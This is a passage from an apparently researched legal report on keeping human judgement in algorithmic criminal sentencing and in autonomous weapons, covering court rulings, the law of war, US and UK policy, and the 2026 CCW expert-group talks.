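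The rule can also work against defendants, because a low score cannot mitigate a sentence any more than a high one can aggravate it. On the same day as Malenchik's case, the court decided that of J.S., who had complained that the trial judge ignored his relatively low LSI-R score. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) records that the justices took up the case to settle this point together with Malenchik's.

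The Indiana Supreme Court was more specific than its Wisconsin counterpart about how a defendant can challenge a score. Defendants receive the pre-sentence report in advance and can offer contrary evidence, or challenge the test's administration or its usefulness in their case. Much of the LSI-R is open to challenge because the person administering it has to judge things like the defendant's attitudes, friends and family relations. Malenchik had complained that his lawyer did not receive the scoring sheets, but the justices thought access to the reported results was enough.

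In Virginia, Delegate Cliff Hayes sponsored a bill to prevent over-reliance on AI and keep human judgement central to decisions about liberty, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). An earlier version of the bill, summarised in Plural Policy's *HB 1642* (2025), said that an AI tool's recommendation could not be the "sole basis" for a decision. Legislators then accepted changes from the governor, and the act approved on 2 April 2025 does not contain those words.

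The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) covers decisions from pre-trial detention to parole, including sentencing. It requires the judicial officer or other responsible person to make the decision, and prohibits any decision made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". This wording was still in force in June 2026.

The dropped phrase would have given defendants a stronger argument. If a judge always imposed whatever the software recommended, a lawyer could have argued that the recommendation was the sole basis for each sentence. The prosecution can now answer that a judge was involved, and the statute does not define involvement. A court could still read the duty to *make* the decision as requiring real judgement. The statute allows only those challenges to an AI recommendation that the law already permits.

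### China, Colombia, Brazil and Malaysia

A December 2022 opinion on AI in the courts from China's Supreme People's Court provides that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes, and that judges may use its output only as a reference. Judges remain responsible for their rulings and may stop using a tool at any time. But the opinion also encourages software that alerts court managers when a judgment deviates from those in similar cases. A judge who knows that a lenient sentence will trigger an alert has a reason to avoid it, despite being formally free to impose it.

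In ruling T-323 of August 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judgment into which the judge had copied answers from ChatGPT. The claimant was a child with autism whose family wanted an insurer to cover treatment without extra charges. The court held that AI may not replace a judge in assessing facts, reasoning or deciding. It found no violation, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before turning to ChatGPT. It also told the judiciary's governing council to produce guidelines, which the council issued that December. The case was not criminal, but the reasoning is close to that in Loomis, where the judgment was also upheld because the judge had sufficient reasons without the software's output.

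Brazil has the most direct rule on risk scores. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, issued Resolution 615 in March 2025. It prohibits AI that predicts crime or reoffending from people's traits or behaviour as part of the reasoning for a judicial decision. A Brazilian judge therefore could not justify a sentence with a score like the one Loomis received if an AI system had produced it. Judges may use generative AI to help draft decisions if they check the result and take full responsibility for it. They need not mention this use in the judgment, but the court's internal system must log it automatically.

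In 2020, the courts of the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began using software that recommends the sentence itself. A company owned by the Sarawak government built it using local cases from 2014 to 2019, and it first covered drug possession and rape. Magistrates may depart from the recommendation. The Thomson Reuters Foundation reported in 2022 that they had followed it in about a third of cases, which suggests that they do not accept it automatically.

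Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer in one of the first cases, objected that Malaysia's criminal procedure code did not provide for sentencing software and that using it was unconstitutional, but the magistrate used it. Researchers at the Khazanah Research Institute in Kuala Lumpur worried that the recommendations were based on a small set of past cases. A tool trained on past sentences also reproduces their flaws, and a defendant can learn little from a recommended number of months about the reasons for it. Malaysia's highest court does not appear to have settled the constitutional objection.

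### What a defendant can prove on appeal

These limits look rather different from the position of someone who has already been sentenced and wants to appeal.

| Limit | Where it applies | What the defendant must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on automated judgments | China, Virginia | No person made the decision | A judge's signature usually appears to settle it |
| Ban on using certain evaluations as a basis or in the reasoning | France, Brazil | The judge based the sentence on the evaluation, or used it in the reasoning | The judge can leave it out of the written reasons |
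| Duty to give independent reasons | Wisconsin; Indiana and Colombia reason similarly | The other reasons do not support the outcome | Most defendants have a record or a serious offence that a judge can cite |
| Duty to warn | Wisconsin | The warnings were missing from the report | The appeal court may find that they would have changed nothing |

A missing warning is the easiest breach to prove, because it only requires checking the report, though it is also the least likely to alter a sentence. Violating a ban on automated judgments would presumably undo the whole sentence, but a defendant would need evidence of what the judge did in private, such as a log showing that nobody had opened the file.

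The duty to give independent reasons is more useful because an appeal court can examine those reasons. Examining them tests whether the sentence is justified, not whether the score influenced it. A judge might add a year because of a score and then justify the whole sentence by citing the defendant's record. In Wisconsin, a defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, which is very difficult if the transcript also contains proper factors.

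Both the French ban and the Wisconsin rule also give judges a reason not to mention a score they have read, because the defence gains a ground of appeal only if the judge discusses it openly. Abrahamson's proposal would reduce this problem where the score is in the file, since failing to discuss it would itself be an error visible in the transcript. Brazil's automatic logs could also help if defence lawyers can obtain them, but the logs cover only generative AI used in drafting.

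### Mandatory sentencing grids

A fixed rule can bind a judge as tightly as software can. The US federal sentencing guidelines are a grid with 43 levels of offence seriousness and six categories of criminal history. The judge adds and subtracts points to find the cell that gives the sentencing range in months. At level 20, the range is 33 to 41 months for someone with little or no record and 70 to 87 months for someone in the highest category. From 1987 to 2005, judges had to sentence within the range unless they could justify one of a limited number of departures.

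The Supreme Court ended mandatory federal sentencing guidelines in *United States v. Booker* (2005) because judges, rather than juries, were finding facts that raised the maximum sentence, not because the guidelines limited judges' discretion. The Constitution generally lets a legislature fix a sentence in advance, except in death penalty cases and when the sentence is life without parole for a juvenile. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the Court upheld a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing 672 grams of cocaine.

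Mandatory minimums remove individual judgement, and courts enforce them every day. This poses a problem for anyone who objects to sentencing software on the same ground. The Indiana Supreme Court was consistent, however, since it had already disapproved of any attempt to derive a sentence from "some algorithm" based on the number and definition of the crimes.

There are still good reasons to treat a grid differently from a secret score. Legislators or a public commission adopt it openly and can be held responsible for it. A defendant can read it before trial and work out the result. If the judge chooses the wrong cell, the defendant can prove the error on appeal much more easily than in Loomis. A grid also depends mainly on what the defendant has done, while a risk score may depend on how other people with similar backgrounds behaved, which the defendant cannot change or answer for.

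These differences concern secrecy, public authority and the kind of facts used, and none of them requires a person to weigh the individual case. If a statute fixed one penalty for an offence and a computer applied it, a human reviewer could check the offender's identity, the conviction and the arithmetic, but could not choose a fairer sentence. The French commissioners of 1975 thought computers harmless for applying precise rules to objective data, so on their view this computer would be acceptable. Someone who believes every prisoner is entitled to individual judgement would have to object to the statute too.

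A legislature could also write a risk score into a public sentencing grid. Virginia has had a mild version since 2002, a risk worksheet in its advisory guidelines that helps identify nonviolent offenders for alternatives to prison. A mandatory version that lengthened sentences for people with high scores would be open to inspection, unlike COMPAS. But it would still conflict with Wisconsin's ban on using scores to set the severity of a sentence. In France, it would conflict with Article 95 if the score evaluated personality, unless parliament also amended that article.

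## What the law of war requires of a person before an attack

No treaty in force expressly forbids an attack in which a machine alone chooses the target. The 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention comes closest, since a mine that explodes when someone approaches is a crude autonomous weapon. It covers only mines, though, and binds only the states that have joined it.

Any argument that the law already requires a human decision has to rely on general rules on attacks. The fullest recent version of this argument is in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross first published in late 2025. Russia, the United States and Turkey read the same rules as leaving more for each state to decide.

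Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. Russia is a party to it, but the United States and Turkey are not. Similar rules bind every state as customary law, which forms when states consistently act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. Governments disagree about how much of the protocol has become customary law.

### Precautions: Article 57

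Article 57 provides the best textual support for requiring a human decision, because it addresses its main list of precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people must take every feasible step to verify the target and limit civilian harm. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking account of military and humanitarian considerations.

A planner can take many of the required precautions hours ahead, but calling off an attack depends on what someone learns at the last moment. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The clause does not specify who must cancel, so a state could argue that software may do it. But software will stop an attack only for changes its designers anticipated. To stop it for other changes, a person needs a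 live view of the area and a working link to the weapon.

### Distinction and proportionality: Articles 48 and 51

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to observe the principle of distinction "at all times". Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time.

A tank or a warship meets this test by its nature, so a planner can usually classify it in advance. A civilian lorry that carries soldiers to the front meets it only while carrying them. Whether a person may lawfully be attacked can change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands, and another who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Their movements could look alike to a sensor, but attacking the first soldier would be unlawful. If there is doubt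 about whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that they are.

Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including disproportionate ones. No formula converts civilian harm and military advantage into a common unit, so the attacker has to judge whether the harm would be excessive. To make this judgement in advance, a commander has to predict who will be near the target when the weapon strikes. That prediction becomes harder as the search area grows and more time passes before the strike.

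### Weapons review and the Martens clause

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers do this long before any attack, so they can assess the weapon's normal and expected uses but not a particular strike. The ICRC says the state must review the weapon again if the way it selects targets later changes, for example through machine learning. A favourable review does not relieve the commander of the duties in Article 57.

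The Martens clause, which dates from 1899, says that in cases no treaty addresses, people remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". It matters here because it can be used to argue that letting a machine decide to kill is unlawful in itself, even if the machine makes few mistakes, though the clause prescribes no judgement before an attack. According to L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a summary of an ICRC meeting on the subject, humanitarian agencies base this argument on the loss of human agency and dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility.

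The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the Martens Clause had proved effective in dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But the judges did not ban nuclear weapons on the basis of the clause alone, and lawyers still dispute whether it can create a prohibition or only help interpret other rules. The ICRC left it out of its position paper. The clause offers stronger support for a new treaty than for convicting an officer.

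### The Red Cross's reading

The ICRC holds that only people can carry out these legal duties. Machines may perform technical tasks, but a person must determine whether an attack is lawful and remains accountable for that decision.

Much of the ICRC's reasoning depends on when an attack begins. In its view, an attack occurs each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a target, and that attack begins when a person activates the weapon. Nobody intervenes afterwards, so a person must make the assessment by then. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this, but it finds support in a 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

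The user must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, wherever and whenever it happens during the operation. This includes allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes after activation. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. If the user cannot understand or predict what the weapon will do, activating it amounts to firing without knowing what will be hit, which is indiscriminate.

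This reading does not require a person to approve each strike. A decision at activation can be enough if the possible outcomes are few and the user can foresee them. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, and it wants a treaty to ban such weapons. However, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the specific bans and restrictions it proposes as additional to existing law, so a commander who ignored one of them today would not necessarily be breaking the law.

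### The reading that leaves control to states

At a preparatory meeting in Geneva in September 2026, Russia's delegate called human control important for complying with the law of war but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. A few days earlier, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the phrase "control and human judgement" in the text that states were about to adopt sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control.

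The American position is less definite. At the same meeting as Russia, the US delegate welcomed the group's explanation of why control and human judgement are necessary for compliance, but said states needed more time to work out how the existing rules apply.

A court assesses proportionality by what the attacker could expect, so the number of civilians killed does not by itself determine whether an attack was lawful. Arguably, the law requires somebody to make this assessment but lets each state decide who makes it, when, and with what equipment. Additional Protocol I partly supports this reading, since Article 48 is addressed to the parties to the conflict and no article mentions an operator who watches each strike. Armies have also long used weapons that nobody can recall once fired, such as artillery shells.

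The ICRC can answer that a gunner at least chooses where the shell will land, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon does not know what it will hit. But the other side can argue that the ICRC would have less need to call for a treaty if the existing rules clearly contained the limits it wants. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what those rules imply and that a treaty would settle the matter.

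Military practice gives the ICRC's position some support. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and that an operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. This practice may reflect caution more than a sense of legal duty, and it may not last. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites Ukrainian intelligence reports that Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025. The drone can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator.

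### A radar an hour away

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, then dives into it. Suppose a commander launches one that homes in on the signals of air-defence radars. It takes an hour to reach the area and searches for another hour. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and destroys radars this way.

Military radars are military objectives by nature, and that is unlikely to change during the hour a munition spends searching for one. The commander still has to know whether the munition could mistake another signal, such as a civilian airport's radar, for its target. Knowing who will be nearby is harder, because a crew can drive a mobile radar into a village within the hour and the commander does not know which radar the munition will find. The estimate of civilian harm therefore has to cover every place a radar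 might plausibly be.

The military advantage is easier to assess. If the launch is part of a concerted attack on the enemy's air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that the commander may weigh each strike in light of the whole attack.

If the search area is open sea or empty desert, the launch can be lawful on either reading, although no person chooses the particular radar. The two readings lead to different results when the area includes a town. The ICRC would expect the commander to shrink the area, shorten the search, or have the strike monitored by an operator who can stop it. The law may require the commander to choose another weapon that allows a last check, if using it is feasible.

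The ICRC does not accept that technical features alone satisfy the duty to take precautions. A government that prefers its own form of control might instead cite a small warhead, extensive testing, and software that prevents strikes outside set coordinates. The ICRC has the better argument, because these measures do not let the commander know who is standing next to the radar. However, the duty extends only to feasible precautions, and live supervision may not be feasible if the enemy jams every radio link and any alternative would lead to the deaths of several aircrews. The commander would then have to judge proportionality without live supervision, and might have to exclude the town from the search.

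### Lethal force outside armed conflict

Soldiers may kill enemy fighters because they belong to a hostile group, but police officers may use potentially lethal force only as a last resort, when it is strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. The UN Human Rights Committee explained these limits on police in General Comment 36 (2018), its interpretation of the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

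A person has to assess that threat when it arises. An officer who programs a drone in the morning cannot know whether a man it encounters that afternoon will be about to shoot someone or will have put his gun down. The ICRC concludes that using autonomous weapons against people in law enforcement would probably be incompatible with human rights law.

General Comment 36 also says that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment", in war or in peace, unless they have established that the weapons' use conforms with the right to life and other international law. The Human Rights Committee's general comments do not bind states, but courts often consult them.

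Under European human rights law, a state can violate the right to life even if the person who fired honestly relied on wrong information. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers had shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar after a briefing that the suspects could set off a car bomb by remote control. The suspects had no detonator on them, and there was no bomb in the car. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed the briefing, but held by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had allowed too little for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. By the same reasoning, a state could be responsible if a police officer, acting in good faith, shot someone because software had wrongly identified him as an attacker.

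### American and British policy

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

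The directive does not define "appropriate" or require anyone to approve each strike. Just Security reports that American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. The directive does specify that a weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or obtain further input from an operator.

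New autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects are exempt. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt. The directive does not cover mines or cyber operations.

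The radar munition would probably need senior approval, because "any air-defence radar in this area" looks too broad to be a specific group. But the boundary is uncertain. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The operator selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that seem to have been part of that formation.

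The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and now requires a review every year. The directive had no fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised version appears to be public. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the defence secretary how he would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

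In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a statutory requirement, which the Pentagon could not change on its own. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require operators to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or stop it, and would require systems to keep records of their target selection data and logic. It would also urge the Pentagon to maximise its use of these technologies. The draft has no legal force unless it is enacted.

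America's allies use other formulas. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists three such formulas among Australia's coalition partners. In its 2022 policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence opposed systems that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". Under this wording, the ministry could count design, testing and the choice of mission as human involvement, so a person might not see the target before a strike. Unlike the United States, Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it must also comply with the Protocol's Articles 36 and 57.

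### Limits set by suppliers

A company can also restrict how an army uses its software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted contracts that permitted any lawful use. In late February 2026 the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the defence secretary said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, but the case concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, so it could not settle whether an autonomous attack is lawful.

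The White House memorandum of June 2026 makes such limits harder to maintain. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system their personnel depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although an agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, interprets this as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum is mainly about the power to interfere with a system, so a company could arguably still negotiate terms of use before it signs.

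### What a court could enforce

| Source | Who could bring a case | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I and customary law | Another state; a prosecutor, if the breach is a war crime | International courts need jurisdiction, and victims rarely have a direct claim |
| Human rights treaties | The victim or relatives | They must show that the state had jurisdiction over the victim |
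| General Comment 36 | Nobody directly | It is an interpretation, which a court may follow or not |
| Directive 3000.09 | Nobody outside the US government, in practice | It is an internal policy, which the Pentagon can change or waive |
| British policy | Possibly someone affected, by judicial review | Judges are reluctant to review military operations |
| A supplier's terms of use | The supplier | The government can buy elsewhere, and victims are not parties to the contract |

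Even binding rules can be hard to enforce in court. Relatives of two men killed by an American drone strike in Yemen in 2012 sued in the United States. In *Jaber v. United States* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because it considered the decision to strike a political question. Members of the family also sued Germany over the American base at Ramstein, which relays drone data. In July 2025 the German Federal Constitutional Court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad from violations of the law of war, but it rejected the claim because it did not see enough signs of a serious danger of systematic violations.

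### What a commander must know

To win a criminal conviction, a prosecutor has to prove what was in an individual's mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers intentionally directing an attack against civilians and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Failing to take precautions under Article 57 is not a separate crime in the statute.

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon should know what its sensors detect, what its target profile includes, and how it may fail or be deceived in that day's conditions. If test reports showed that the weapon regularly misidentified buses as troop carriers and the commander sent it down a busy road, a prosecutor would have good evidence of knowledge. Without such reports, the commander could say the strike was a malfunction.

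Nominal approval creates a similar difficulty, because an officer who approves a target without looking at the evidence may not know that the person is a civilian. For the crime of disproportionate attack, the court's official definition requires the accused to have personally judged the harm excessive, on the information available at the time. An officer who never weighed the harm made no such judgement, and is therefore harder to convict than one who studied the evidence and went ahead anyway.

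In *Galić* (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a reckless attack on civilians can count as wilful. It assessed proportionality by what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected from the available information. Under that approach, an officer is less able to avoid liability by not reading the available information. This older case law is stricter than that of the International Criminal Court, which has generally not accepted recklessness as enough for a conviction unless its statute says otherwise for a particular crime.

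Charging the officer's superior raises the same problem. Under the protocol, superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing a breach, and did not take all feasible measures to stop it. The International Criminal Court's statute applies a "should have known" test to military commanders. Both rules require wrongdoing by a subordinate, and a weapon does not count as one. If the officer who approved the strike lacked the intent for a crime, the superior may have no crime to answer for. A superior who designed a procedure that left no time for checks might be liable as a direct participant, but the prosecutor would have to prove the superior's own intent or knowledge.

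This difficulty existed before target-selection software. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building the Taliban had seized, and killed 42 people in the attack. US military investigators found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary measures, and none faced criminal charges. The investigators could ask the crew why they had chosen that building. With software, records like those in the Senate draft would show why it selected a target, but a prosecutor would also need evidence of what the approving officer saw and how long they spent on it.

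## What states have agreed at the UN on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. In September 2026 they agreed, in an expert group's report, on a description of these weapons and on the need for "control and human judgement" over them. The report creates no legal duties of its own. In November they gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

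### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that may injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Separate protocols set the rules on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol or even a mandate to negotiate one.

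According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on these weapons. The first meeting took place in 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts followed in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The group's members represent their governments and adopt its reports by consensus.

In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. The group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as delegations discussed it.

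The UN General Assembly has dealt with autonomous weapons in parallel with the Geneva talks. It can pass resolutions by majority, but they are only recommendations. Resolution 79/62 led to informal consultations, where the Dutch chair briefed other governments on the Geneva talks. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that 163 countries voted for another resolution in one of the Assembly's committees on 29 October 2026. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General recommended that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

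### Which weapons the text covers

The expert group's report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is dated 4 September 2026. That evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice in which a meeting continues as if its deadline had not passed. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day.

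Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of weapons and technological components "operating together" and "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The engagement must be one that "results in loss of life" and happens "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Software that only recommends targets to an officer does not fit this description.

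Before the group adopted the report, the chair stated for the record how the group understood the paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript. Under that understanding, whether a system is covered depends on what it can do. The group had considered wording based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. A drone that can kill people unaided is therefore covered even if its makers designed it to destroy empty vehicles.

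The chair also explained the exception for a "specific group of targets". It applies if the people who plan or carry out the attack have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular enemy formation. It does not apply if they choose only a class of targets and the weapon selects which members to attack. A munition that searches an area for any air-defence radar is therefore an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25. The exception closely resembles the American one for semi-autonomous weapons, and both leave it unclear whether a drone swarm qualifies if its target formation scatters before the swarm arrives.

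Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, thinks the description leaves key questions open. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), he focuses on the words "operating together". Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated, which Sari takes to mean that the weapon needs them to work. On that reading, a military weather station would not count as part of the weapon, because a missile battery can fire without the station's data.

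"Operating together" could cover a much looser network. One sensor might spot a possible target, another confirm it, and a weapon elsewhere fire, with the roles changing from one strike to the next. People could not always tell in advance which equipment made up the weapon system. The chair told delegates that the new words meant the same as the old ones and only avoided terms that delegations understood differently, but Sari doubts this.

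His other concern is the word "capable". Read literally, it could make a sensor part of a weapon system merely because its data may one day contribute to an autonomous strike. States party to Additional Protocol I might then have to review the sensor as they would a new weapon. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but says it is unclear whether states intended it. The answer matters to reviewers because a sensor that works well for surveillance may be too unreliable to be the only source of data for an attack.

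### What the text prohibits

The draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what the group had provisionally accepted nine months before the end. It contained three bans on use:

- autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot be used lawfully;
- autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires;
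- attacks by autonomous weapons on civilians or civilian objects.

A commander who broke any of these bans would already be breaking the law of war. The second ban is still useful because it applies a general rule to weapons that choose their own targets. In August 2026, the ICRC named it as one of the provisions that states had to keep.

France's delegate says the September report has the same two-part structure of prohibitions and regulations. Human Rights Watch says the report restricts systems that cannot comply with international law.

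The December draft also included a paragraph against states manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair removed it on 3 September, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is the language of treaties, and that he thought "should" might weaken obligations states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to cover transfers and weapons reaching the wrong hands.

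### Control and human judgement

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The September report changed this to "control and human judgement", so "human" no longer comes before "control".

According to a United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate said the change mattered because readers may take "human judgement and control", as a single concept, to mean that a person must control the system throughout its operation. Israel considers that people can exercise judgement in other ways, such as designing the system, setting its limits, planning the mission and deciding to activate it. The United Kingdom also supported the change. Its delegate argued that human control is only one of the controls an armed force may need, and that the essential point is to keep human judgement in applying the law.

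Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the meeting, urged delegates to attach "human" to both words. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Under the draft, they could do so directly or indirectly. Bangladesh's delegate warned that this must not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural". After the report was adopted, Italy's delegate still described the human role as direct or indirect, so the wording that worried Bangladesh seems to have stayed in the text.

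The two sides are closer on constant supervision than the argument over word order suggests. The ICRC told the same meeting that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat. The ICRC's position could allow such a system if its users have limited what it can hit.

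The remaining dispute is over the limits themselves. The December draft listed measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
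- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

During the last week, Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked making these safeguards optional. The ICRC agreed that states must not treat them as optional and said they already reflected military practice. Canada disagreed, saying the measures were not existing obligations and did not all have to be applied together. On that view, a state could choose the measures that suited the circumstances.

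The September report also lists measures, but Panama's delegate regretted the loss of some that would have guided people in applying judgement and control in practice. France's delegate said that limits on a system changing its own mission parameters, among other subjects, still needed work. Anyone relying on a particular measure should quote it from CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 itself, because delegations were still changing the wording and paragraph numbers on the last day.

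### What disappeared before September

| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | By the end of the September 2026 session |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | A "functionally integrated combination" of parts | Parts "operating together" |
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Permitted targets | Military objects only | Restriction removed by July 2026 |
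| Manufacture and transfer | States shall refrain if the weapon cannot be used lawfully | Paragraph removed |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | References removed |
| Later changes to a weapon | Review any with a significant effect on targeting | No agreement on when and how to review |

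Human Rights Watch says that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text. It also regrets the loss of requirements for predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those words were not in the December draft but were in the July 2026 draft, so delegates added and then removed them within a few months.

According to Human Rights Watch, the final version also narrows the applicable law from all international law to IHL. The chair's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include human rights law where it applies in war, so the narrowing may be less severe than Human Rights Watch suggests. But that phrase would not cover police use of autonomous weapons in a country at peace.

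Austria made the sharpest complaint at a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the outcome was well below Austria's expectations, that important paragraphs had been deleted, and that partly fundamental changes were "brought to the table by a few delegations at last minute". But the delegate also called the result a solid basis for negotiating a protocol. Switzerland and Panama also regretted what was missing and wanted to proceed to negotiations.

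### Turkey's reservations

Turkey made the most detailed statement about the report's legal effect, a few hours before the adoption. Its delegate denied that the phrase "control and human judgement" sets a new standard, and said that the paragraphs containing the word "must" reflect existing obligations and apply to each state only as far as that state is already bound. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and said that joining the consensus did not mean it accepted these paragraphs as settled customary law.

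The delegate also said that paragraph 36(d) allows a weapon to perform autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. Self-protection could be a large exception, because if it includes firing at whoever attacks the weapon, a person may have authorised force without knowing when or against whom the weapon would use it.

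These are one state's views and do not bind other states, but they would make it hard to use the September text in court as evidence of customary law.

### The proposed ban on weapons that target people

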